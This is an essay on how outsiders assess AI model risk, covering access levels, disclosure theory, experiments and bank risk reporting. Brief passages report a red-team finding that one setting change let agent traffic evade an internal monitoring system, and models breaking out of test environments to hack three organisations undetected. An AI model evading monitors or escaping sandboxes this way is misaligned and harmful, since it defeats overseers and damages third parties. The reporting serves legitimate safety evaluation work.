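# Assessing the Risks of AI Models from Outside

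## What an outsider can see of an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or actions in response to what a user sends it. Its risk is the likelihood and size of the harm it could do, through its own behaviour or through misuse. The company that built the model can examine it in detail, but most people who have to make decisions about it cannot. An outsider, or third party, is anyone assessing a model who neither built it nor answers to its developer. Outsiders work mainly from what the developer publishes and what they learn by using the model.

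### What developers keep back

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. It adjusts them little by little until the model is good at predicting a vast collection of text and other material, and further training then shapes how the model answers. Engineers can usually work out what ordinary software will do by reading its source code, but they can't work out what a model will do by reading its weights. Developers also add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, use separate programs called classifiers to screen what users type and what the model returns, and monitor for abuse.

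Some developers publish their models' weights, but the companies with the most capable ("frontier") models mostly keep weights, data and the details of safeguards to themselves. They do this partly for commercial reasons, since a rival could copy the way a company selects and cleans its data. They also worry about theft, because anyone who copies the file of weights has a working model and can strip out its safeguards. Misuse is a concern too, because an exact account of what a filter blocks helps people get past it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers these risks for each kind of access. Some are surprisingly indirect. For example, an evaluator who sees only the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can work back from them to parts of its internal design.

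These reasons are real, but they are also convenient. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a claim of trade secrecy can hide bias, inefficiency or corner-cutting as easily as it can protect a valuable invention, so courts and regulators should not accept it without scrutiny. They also point out that disclosure need not be all or nothing, since a company can show a regulator or an auditor information that it would keep from competitors.

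### Levels of access

An outsider can at least read public documents, above all the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A reader can learn from it which dangers the developer says it tested for, but not necessarily what the developer left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail for a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

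Black-box access means being able to send a model inputs and see its outputs, and nothing more. Any paying customer has it, though outside evaluators sometimes get a version of the model before release, or one without the training that makes it refuse requests. This access can settle whether the model will write a given piece of attack code when asked in a particular way. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, value such evidence because it clearly comes from the system under test, and they argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, though whether it is enough for a serious audit is disputed. Black-box testing cannot settle whether a wording the tester never tried would get the code. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts only twenty tokens long. Testers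 therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, report that such guessing is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour the model otherwise never shows.

With grey-box access, an outsider gets some additional outputs or controls. Token probabilities are the simplest example. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only sample would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data the tester chooses, helps determine whether a model that fails at a dangerous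 task lacks the ability or just isn't using it. If a short period of fine-tuning brings out the ability, the model probably had it already. (Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify the ordinary kind as grey-box.) Neither technique shows whether the questions in a public test were already in the training data, in which case a good score may reflect memory more than skill.

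An outsider can study a developer's confidential information (training records, test logs, incident files and interviews with staff) without holding the model's weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic in March 2026. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. This work showed that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning the model from outside would not have revealed it. But records cover only what people have already tried or noticed, so they don't show how the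 model would act in a situation it hasn't yet faced.

White-box access lets a tester examine the model's weights and internal computations. For any input, the tester can calculate which small changes would push the output towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The tester can also look for internal patterns associated with, say, honesty or lying. This is the best available way to test whether a model has abilities or behaviours that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. It does not show whether the company would delay a release in response to the findings, or which employees can run the model with the filters off. The highest level of access therefore does not include everything available at the lower levels. Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each kind of access permits, and make plain that an evaluator with the weights but no records cannot review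 how the developer chose its data.

How much an outside evaluator can learn also depends on time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term it leaves vague, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators get much less time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. An evaluator may well learn less from a few days of deep access than from a longer period of shallow access.

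### Who the outsiders are

A hospital or software firm deciding whether to buy a model cares mainly about its own use of it, which it can test, and much less about what strangers might do with the same model. An insurer has to set a price for the harm or refuse to cover it, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether. Insurers have particular reason to be cautious because thousands of policyholders may rely on the same faulty model, which could fail for all of them in the same week. Investors want to know how much a serious incident would cost the companies they invest in.

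Regulators must decide what to permit or license, often without an insider's access to the models. A June 2026 executive order in the United States set up a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, but the Hoover Institution (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. Financial supervisors are even further removed, because the banks they oversee increasingly use models that somebody else built. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) contrasts these models with the old credit scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for long periods and that an inspector could trace to documents in the bank's own files.

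Finally, researchers and journalists have to decide whether to warn the public. A false alarm damages their credibility, but silence may do much greater harm to other people. The same evidence can therefore be enough for one outsider and useless to another. For example, a week of trials may justify buying a model to summarise invoices but would be a poor basis for insuring the developer against catastrophe.

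### Two separate difficulties

The developer knows more than the outsider and gains from looking safe. It wants sales, investment and an early release date, and it decides what to test, what to publish and which outsiders get access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts on behalf of another that cannot fully monitor it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes bank supervision this way, with the supervisor trying to make the bank act in society's interest. Cofone and Strandburg apply the idea to the people who build and run decision-making algorithms.

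The gap also harms the market. Suppose one developer spends heavily on safety and another spends little, but both describe their models as rigorously tested. Buyers who cannot tell the models apart will pay the same for both, so the careful developer makes less profit and has a reason to stop spending so much on safety. This is adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues think AI markets are prone to it.

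The other difficulty is that developers do not know everything about their own models, so some facts would stay hidden even if every developer were perfectly honest. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models, during tests of their hacking ability, had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. Charnock and colleagues mention that these incidents at first went undetected, so Anthropic could not have disclosed them at the time. Test results are also hard to generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make them informative outside the settings of the test.

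An outsider may lack information because the company withholds it or because the company doesn't have it, and these problems call for different remedies. Penalties for false statements, or an inspector with a right to see the files, can make a company reveal what it already knows. If the company doesn't know, somebody has to run new experiments or invent better ones. "We have not been able to establish this" may be the most accurate sentence in a system card, but an insurer still can't use it to set a price.

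### Why banks are a useful comparison

Bank regulators faced this problem long before AI developers existed. Donald Morgan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summed up their view as "Banks are black boxes" and observed that there was almost no evidence for it. In *Rating Banks*, Morgan (2000) looked for evidence in 7,862 bonds that American firms issued between 1983 and 1993. He reasoned that the two big rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, should disagree more often about firms whose risk is hard to see.

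The rating agencies disagreed more about the bonds of banks and insurers than about those of other issuers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.45 on the bonds of non-banks, 0.30 on those of banks and 0.09 on those of insurers. After adjusting for a bond's rating, maturity and size, the agencies were about 18 percentage points more likely to disagree if the issuer was a bank. Morgan traced the disagreement to two kinds of asset in particular, loans and trading positions. Loans are opaque because the bank knows its borrowers and outsiders do not, and trading positions are opaque because the bank can change them instantly. Both have rough counterparts in AI, where the developer has watched the model through months of training and can alter it, or its filters, overnight.

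This evidence is indirect. The rating agencies disagreed about banks more often after 1986, when investors had begun to doubt that the government would always rescue a large bank, so the agencies may have been as unsure about a rescue as about the banks themselves. Morgan also acknowledges an earlier study by Flannery and colleagues, who compared trading in matched pairs of banks and other firms and found little evidence that banks were especially opaque. Still, his result seems good enough to support the modest claim that professional analysts with strong incentives to be accurate find banks unusually hard to assess.

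Other features of banking also apply to AI. Large banks calculate part of their required capital with their own risk models, so the supervisor has to judge a model it did not build, and the bank profits if that model understates the risk. Large failures are rare, so a few years without one prove little. When a bank fails, deposit insurance and other banks may bear part of the loss, while the shareholders keep the gains of the good years. An AI developer's mistakes can also harm people who never bought anything from it. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also finds finance the more useful comparison, although an AI catastrophe more obviously resembles a nuclear accident. The banking record is somewhat encouraging too. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026) reports that bank examiners' ratings reflect public data but add non-public insight,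 and that on-site examinations make the ratings more informative.

AI harms, however, are harder to measure than bank losses, which are counted in money and have a long history. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, reports that the failures of First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in the spring of 2023 were the second, third and fourth largest in American history by nominal assets. Nobody could rank AI failures this way, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers, a chatbot that gives false medical advice and a model that helps somebody make a pathogen do different kinds of harm. The most capable systems are also too new, and change too often, to have much of a record.

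Outsiders have to piece their evidence together from several sources. The developer's disclosures are the easiest to get, and there are decades of experience from banks and listed companies with how much readers learn from disclosures. Outsiders can also draw on a model's answers to tests and its behaviour in staged stress scenarios. Where the size of the risk is unknown, a breakeven calculation can at least find how large it would have to be to change the decision. The most privileged evidence available to outsiders is a report by an auditor who has seen the confidential records. It comes with an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves.

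## When a disclosure is informative: theory and experiments

A disclosure is informative if it would change a rational reader's estimate of the risk. Even a true statement is informative only if a safe developer is more likely to make it than a risky one.

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Every developer writes that it takes safety seriously, so reading that statement shouldn't change the estimate. But suppose 90 per cent of careful developers can report that an outside team tried and failed to get past their safeguards, while only 30 per cent of careless ones can. A reader who sees such a report should raise the estimated chance that the developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. If every developer that can make the report does, a reader who finds no report should lower the estimate to 12.5 per cent. Much of the theory is about how to interpret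 a missing disclosure.

### Cheap talk and checkable claims

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 model, a sender who knows the facts gives a message to a receiver who acts on it. The receiver can learn roughly what the facts are if their interests are close, but learns nothing if the sender wants the receiver to believe the best whatever the facts are. If readers believed any developer that called its model "very safe", the developers of the most dangerous models would make the same claim, and readers would then be wrong to believe it.

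A verifiable disclosure is a statement that someone other than its author can check and could find false. For example, "This version of the model gave a harmful answer to 12 of these 400 questions" is verifiable if someone outside the company can access the questions and that version of the model. "We test our models rigorously" is not verifiable, because no finding would clearly contradict it. A developer can still choose to say nothing, but if it lies in a verifiable disclosure, there is a real chance it will be caught.

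Some promises are informative even though nobody can check them when they are made, because they would be expensive for a firm with something to hide. Warranties work this way, and Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure also dealt with them. The maker of an unreliable car loses more by promising free repairs than the maker of a reliable one. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate anyone its model harms, though the promise would mean little if the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

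### How silence becomes bad news

Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, almost every firm will disclose what it knows even if no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling. In a simple example, many firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It can publish that score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. Readers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they assume each one has the average score of the silent group.

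If every firm is silent, readers estimate each firm's score at 50. A firm with a score of 80 looks 30 points worse than it is, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. Readers then know that the silent firms score between 0 and 50, and they lower their estimate to 25. A firm with a score of 40, which had benefited from staying silent, now has a reason to publish too, and the estimate halves with each round.

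| Round | Scores of firms still silent | Readers' estimate of a silent firm | Firms that now publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

The process ends with the firm that scores 0, which neither gains nor loses by publishing. Silence then means the worst possible score. The rounds only illustrate the reasoning, since a firm that can work this out will publish immediately.

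If AI developers behaved like this, regulators would only have to make safety claims easy to prove and hard to fake, and would not need to require disclosure. But voluntary disclosure is usually far from complete. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law makes them, and that universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well. In such cases, at least one of the conditions for unraveling must be missing.

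### Why firms still keep quiet

One condition is that publishing a score does not in itself hurt the firm. Robert Verrecchia worked out in 1983 what happens when it does. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a firm as much as losing 10 points would. A firm with a score of 20 is then left with 10 if it publishes. If it keeps quiet, readers give it the average score of the firms that don't publish, which range from 0 to 20, so it also gets 10. Firms above 20 therefore publish and firms below 20 don't. The cut-off is always twice the loss from publishing, so when that loss is 50 points, practically no firm publishes.

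A system card might give no result for a test of whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen. The developer might have withheld the result because the details would help attackers or competitors. It might also not have run the test, since a developer with a fairly safe model may decide that the test isn't worth paying for. Readers should still rate the model as less safe when the result is missing, but they shouldn't assume the worst.

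Developers can exaggerate the harms of disclosure, however. Cofone and Strandburg argue that firms can publish the error rates of decision-making algorithms, and how the errors are distributed across groups of people, without giving away trade secrets or helping anybody game the system. The same reasoning seems to apply to many safety tests. A developer may have a good reason to conceal the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, but this isn't a reason to conceal what proportion of the tested prompts got past them.

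Unraveling also requires readers to know that the firm has the information. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. Suppose a quarter of the firms have never measured their safety and can't prove that they haven't. These firms would score 50 on average, and they are silent because they have nothing to publish. A firm that has measured its safety and got a bad score can now stay silent too, because readers can't distinguish it from the firms that never measured.

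To calculate the size of the effect, let *p* be the share of firms that have no score to publish and *s* the score that readers estimate for a silent firm. Every firm with a known score below *s* stays silent, and these firms average *s*/2. The silent group therefore consists of the firms without a score, which are a share *p* of all firms and would average 50, and the firms hiding a score, which are a share (1 − *p*) × *s*/100 and average *s*/2. Readers are right on average only if *s* equals the average of the whole silent group, which gives *s* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*). If *p* is a quarter, *s* is about 33, and half of the silent firms never ran the test while the other half are hiding the result. Even if only one firm in a hundred has no score, readers estimate a silent firm's score at about 9 instead of 0.

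This case probably fits AI better than the simple explanation based on cost, because outsiders often can't tell which tests a developer ran. It also gives developers a reason to avoid testing. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality, so that nobody can later demand it. A fairly cheap remedy would be to require each developer to state, for every test on a standard list, whether it ran the test. The statement would reveal no results, but outsiders would know which developers had results to withhold and would again have reason to be suspicious when those developers didn't disclose them.

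*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats these models as special cases of one theory, in which each firm knows its own cost of disclosure and readers can only guess at it. If the cost is zero for every firm, the result is unraveling. A fixed positive cost gives Verrecchia's model. A cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's, because a firm that never ran a test is in the same position as one with an infinite cost of publishing the result. The cost can also be negative, for example if a firm expects to be sued for keeping quiet.

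In theory, even when disclosure is costly, all firms may disclose their bad news, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, readers may mark silent firms down so far that all of them would rather bear the cost of disclosing. Full disclosure is then the only possible outcome. In other cases full and partial disclosure are both possible, and Bertomeu and colleagues think that partial disclosure is more plausible. They argue that silent firms can propose a kinder interpretation of their silence, and that readers have good reason to accept it if exactly the firms that gain from it adopt it. They also find that uncertainty about the costs can reduce disclosure, at least when costs are low on average or vary a great deal.

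Bertomeu and colleagues then applied the model to 19,060 firm-years of data on whether companies forecast their own earnings. Many of these companies published bad forecasts, although the older theories imply that no firm will publish news below some threshold. Companies whose earnings later beat expectations were only slightly more likely to have made a forecast. The estimates imply a 34 per cent chance for a company whose earnings exactly matched analysts' expectations, and 38 per cent for one whose earnings were a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher. The earnings prospects of companies that published no forecast were on average only 0.11 standard deviations below what analysts expected.

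So silence was only slightly bad news in these data. The estimates depend on the assumption that a company's cost of disclosure is unrelated to how good its news is. That is doubtful for AI, where the most worrying results may well be the most dangerous to describe. An outsider shouldn't conclude from a gap in a system card that the model failed the test. The gap is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, which may be more informative than the gap itself.

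### Readers who don't notice silence

All these theories assume that readers think about why a firm is silent. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number or leave the message blank, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, whereas senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the message is blank.

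Senders revealed a 4 or a 5 about 95 per cent of the time and a 3 more than 80 per cent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 per cent of the time and a 1 only 11 per cent. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it, because receivers guessed too high after a blank message. Receivers who never learned the hidden numbers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. Jin and colleagues also asked participants about their beliefs. Senders were right on average about how receivers would guess, but receivers underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s. Some people who had hidden low numbers as senders still guessed too high after a blank message when they became receivers.

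Feedback made a large difference. In sessions where participants learned the true number after every round, they behaved roughly as the theory predicts by the end. Showing people overall statistics on how often senders had hidden each number did not have the same effect. In the 2021 published version, Jin and colleagues conclude that many readers are "insufficiently skeptical" unless they get repeated feedback.

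Readers of AI disclosures rarely get this kind of feedback. A customer who overlooks a missing test result probably won't learn what the test would have shown, and a serious accident may not happen for years, if at all. The laboratory task was also easier because the receivers saw a blank space where the number should have been. Someone reading a long system card has to know which tests could have been included to notice that one is missing. A developer that doesn't run an embarrassing test may therefore face no penalty. Professional analysts should do better than students, but the experiment can't show how much better.

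### A market for AI lemons

In the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, the classic account of adverse selection, the owners of good cars withdraw from the market and leave buyers with the bad ones, or "lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, on how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality and how much disclosure helps them.

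The experiment had 330 participants, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. The tasks were to decide whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan application, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and found out after each decision whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed every round, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

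Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and lemons only 15 per cent of the time on average. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to get about 55 per cent right. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and one lemon in three, so a low score always meant a lemon. With full disclosure, they also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which identified every lemon. Each group with no or partial disclosure had 50 people. The only group with full disclosure had 30 people and faced nine lemons.

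The partial label should be most useful with six lemons. A system picked at random is then right 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than answering alone, but one with a high score is right 65 per cent of the time. The table gives these percentages for each group, along with the improvement participants achieved.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Correct answers from a random system | Correct answers from a system with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with partial disclosure |
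|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The label had no significant effect on how often people used the AI systems. In the groups with no and partial disclosure combined, participants handed over about 60 per cent of decisions when there were three lemons, 48 per cent when there were six and 33 per cent when there were nine. The label did help them pick better systems. It cut the odds of choosing a lemon by about 90 per cent with three lemons, 60 per cent with six and 55 per cent with nine. People who saw no scores picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance. They learned little from experience, and continued to overestimate the number of lemons when there were few and underestimate it when there were many.

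In a market with nine lemons, full disclosure produced about three more correct answers per ten decisions than no disclosure. Participants with full disclosure could identify a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, but they used the AI for only 57.7 per cent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or nearly five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to keep control or still distrusted the systems, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

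The results are good evidence that an incomplete disclosure can help people choose, as long as bad products don't dominate the market. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a real market. Nobody played a seller, so nobody could decide what to disclose, tune a system to get a high score or leave the market as Akerlof described. The scores were free and honestly reported, prices never changed, and participants knew how often a lemon would get a high score. The lemons were also strangely bad. They got only 15 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, far worse than a coin toss, so a buyer who recognised one could do the opposite of what it recommended. Finally, mistakes became obvious at once and harmed only the person who made them. An AI system that usually works well but occasionally does great harm to other people would be much harder to recognise as a lemon.

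### Reporting only the best result

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google between January and March of that year.

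To see what a company could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper's simulation results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The test with identical copies is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a simulation. The 17-point gap was within the margin of error, which only confirms that a company can climb the leaderboard by luck if it is allowed several tries.

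Statistics can show how much luck is worth. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that are equally good. Each score equals the true level plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve. A single version has about a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977<sup>27</sup>, or about 46 per cent. To find the average size of the largest error, let φ(*z*) be the height of the bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) the probability of an error below *z*, with errors measured in standard deviations. The largest of 27 errors then has an average of

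∫ *z* × 27 × φ(*z*) × Φ(*z*)<sup>26</sup> d*z* ≈ 2.0.

On average, the company will publish a score two standard deviations above the truth without improving anything. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. The best of two versions scores about 0.6 standard deviations too high, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The two identical copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95 per cent intervals, one standard deviation was about ten points, and the best of 27 copies would score about 20 points too high.

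The same thing can happen with a safety test, where a low number is good. If 27 equally safe versions average 12 harmful answers on 400 questions and differ only by chance, the best version will give only about six. The company could truthfully publish that version's failure rate, which is about half the real one.

Testing several versions is normal when building a model, and choosing the highest score tends to pick a better version if some really are better than others. The company can remove the luck that comes from picking the highest score by testing the chosen version again and publishing the new score. Readers can also allow for luck if they know how many versions the company tried. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

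More access does not necessarily reveal this kind of selection. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that trains many equally accurate models and keeps the one that gives the answer it wants in a particular case, such as one person's loan application. An auditor who tests the chosen model will find nothing odd about it. Even an auditor who has the training data and code, and can reproduce the model exactly, cannot tell from the code how many others the company threw away. The paper studies relatively simple prediction models rather than chatbots, but the problem of selection is general.

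According to Chou and colleagues, an auditor can catch this only if the company has registered in advance how it will search for a model and choose among the candidates. The auditor then compares the final model with the plan. (If the company had instead altered a finished model by hand, the data and code would be enough to expose the change.) But a company could search first and register the plan afterwards, so somebody outside the company has to be able to establish when the work began.

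### Questions to ask about a disclosure

Few disclosures will pass all of these tests, but one that fails every test should leave a reader's estimate where it was.

- Can somebody else check it? A checker needs to know exactly which version of the model the developer tested, and how. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a trusted outsider can check them in private.
- Did the developer choose the measure before it saw the results? Otherwise it may have picked the test, the threshold or the version of the model that looked best.
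- Does it include the failures and the denominators? "No serious incidents" could refer to fifty conversations or fifty million. Readers also need to know how many versions the developer tried and which tests it abandoned.
- Can readers compare it with what other firms report? A failure rate of 3 per cent is hard to interpret if every developer uses its own questions.
- Would a riskier firm find it costly to say the same? If a careless competitor could copy the sentence into its own system card tomorrow and suffer no consequences, the sentence is cheap talk.

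## What risk reporting by banks and listed companies revealed

Regulators have made banks and listed companies publish information about their risks for decades. Researchers can compare these disclosures with the losses, loan defaults and share prices that followed. Nobody can yet do this on any scale for AI developers. Some kinds of disclosure have been much more informative than others, and the most sophisticated haven't always been the best.

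### Three formats for market risk

Market risk is the risk of losing money because interest rates, exchange rates, share prices or other market prices move. In the early 1990s several organisations, including Barings Bank and Orange County in California, suffered disastrous losses on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed US companies, responded in 1997 with a rule that required companies to quantify their market risk. The SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013), a later edition of the rule, lets each company choose among three formats.

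A company can publish a table of its financial instruments, with their current values and enough detail for readers to work out the payments due in each of the next five years. The table contains no forecast, so readers have to calculate the effect of a price change themselves. Alternatively, the company can publish a sensitivity analysis, which estimates the loss from a particular price change, normally of at least 10 per cent. It doesn't have to estimate how likely that change is. For example, it might report that a 10 per cent fall in the euro would cost it $30 million.

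The remaining option is value at risk (VaR), a company's estimate of the loss it has only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's daily VaR is $1 million at the 99 per cent level, the bank expects to lose more than $1 million on one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more it might lose on such a day.

Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. The bank works out what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 trading days, and the fifth-worst loss is roughly its 99 per cent VaR. Other banks assume that price changes follow a bell curve, or use a computer to generate thousands of artificial days. *How Banks’ Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk* (Liu, Ryan and Tan, 2004) cites earlier research in which the method and the length of the historical period could change the result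 by roughly a factor of ten. The calculation can also require a lot of data. J.P. Morgan Chase's figure for 2001 covered more than 500,000 positions and 220,000 market prices.

VaR's main attraction is that it combines risks that partly cancel out. Bank of America's average VaRs in 2000 for its separate types of risk and sub-portfolios add up to $82.9 million, but the VaR for its whole trading portfolio was only $41.5 million, a figure nobody could have worked out from the separate ones.

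The figures are hard to compare because companies can choose different formats, definitions of loss, time periods and probabilities, even for different parts of the same business. *SEC Market Risk Disclosures* suggests that analysts start from the tables and calculate a sensitivity or a VaR for every company on the same assumptions. Analysts can't do this if they have only a finished VaR, because they can't work back from it to the underlying contracts.

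Simple data can also predict better than modelled data. Liu and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Hodder of banks' interest-rate disclosures. The banks' own sensitivity estimates did not predict changes in their income or the value of their assets, but the repricing gap, a cruder number they reported to regulators, did. The repricing gap is the difference between the assets and the liabilities whose interest rates reset within a given period. Hodder suspected that information had been lost in the banks' modelling assumptions.

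An AI developer could use any of these formats. It could publish a table of every test question with the model's answer, or a sensitivity analysis estimating how many more harmful answers an attacker would get with ten times as many attempts. Its own tests would supply the data for both. It could also publish an equivalent of VaR by stating the number of serious incidents it expects to exceed in only one quarter out of a hundred, but that would need a long record of incidents.

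### Whether VaR predicted trading results

In *How Informative Are Value-at-Risk Disclosures?* (2002), the finance professor Philippe Jorion studied eight large American commercial banks, using data from 1994 to 2000. Jorion found that the value-at-risk figure each bank published for its trading portfolio predicted how variable the bank's trading income would be in the next quarter, and concluded that investors could use the figures to compare the riskiness of different banks' trading.

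Liu and colleagues extended the study to 17 banks, with data from 1997 to early 2002. VaR predicted trading income better at technically sophisticated banks and in later years. It also helped predict how much the return on a bank's shares would vary, although trading is only part of what a bank does. But the researchers caution against assuming that risk figures would work as well for other types of firm, because large banks' trading portfolios are unusually similar and carry a lot of market risk.

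A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses. Regulators require a certain amount of it against market risk, and this capital charge is calculated mostly from VaR. Hirtle, in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, found that changes in a bank's capital charge strongly predicted changes in the volatility of its trading revenue. However, comparing the charges of different banks told readers little more than comparing the sizes of their trading accounts.

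Christophe Pérignon and Daniel Smith reported less encouraging results in *The Level and Quality of Value-at-Risk Disclosure by Commercial Banks* (2010). They scored how much American and international banks disclosed about VaR between 1996 and 2005, and found that the amount rose. They also compared some banks' daily VaRs with the volatility of the trading revenues that followed, and found that the quality of the figures hadn't improved. VaR calculated by historical simulation, by far the most popular method, contained very little information about future volatility.

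The difference is most likely due to the time scale. A bank's VaR should change if the bank takes bigger positions or if markets become more turbulent. Positions vary a great deal between banks and from quarter to quarter, and even a crude VaR model will produce a higher figure when a bank doubles its positions. Turbulence can change within days, and historical simulation handles this badly. A terrible week may raise the figure, which then stays high until that week drops out of the 500-day window, however calm the markets have become. Another daily study, summarised by Liu and colleagues, supports this explanation. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) obtained confidential daily data on six large American banks, from roughly the same period as Jorion's. The banks' VaRs predicted the level and variability of trading profits no better than simple statistical models that used only past profits.

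Banks also had little reason to make VaR respond quickly. Jorion argued in another paper that capital requirements should be reasonably smooth over time, and examined whether they had destabilised markets during the crisis of 1998. If requirements jumped whenever markets moved sharply, banks might all have to sell at the worst moment. But a VaR figure smooth enough for setting capital requirements may not be the best forecast of next week's risk.

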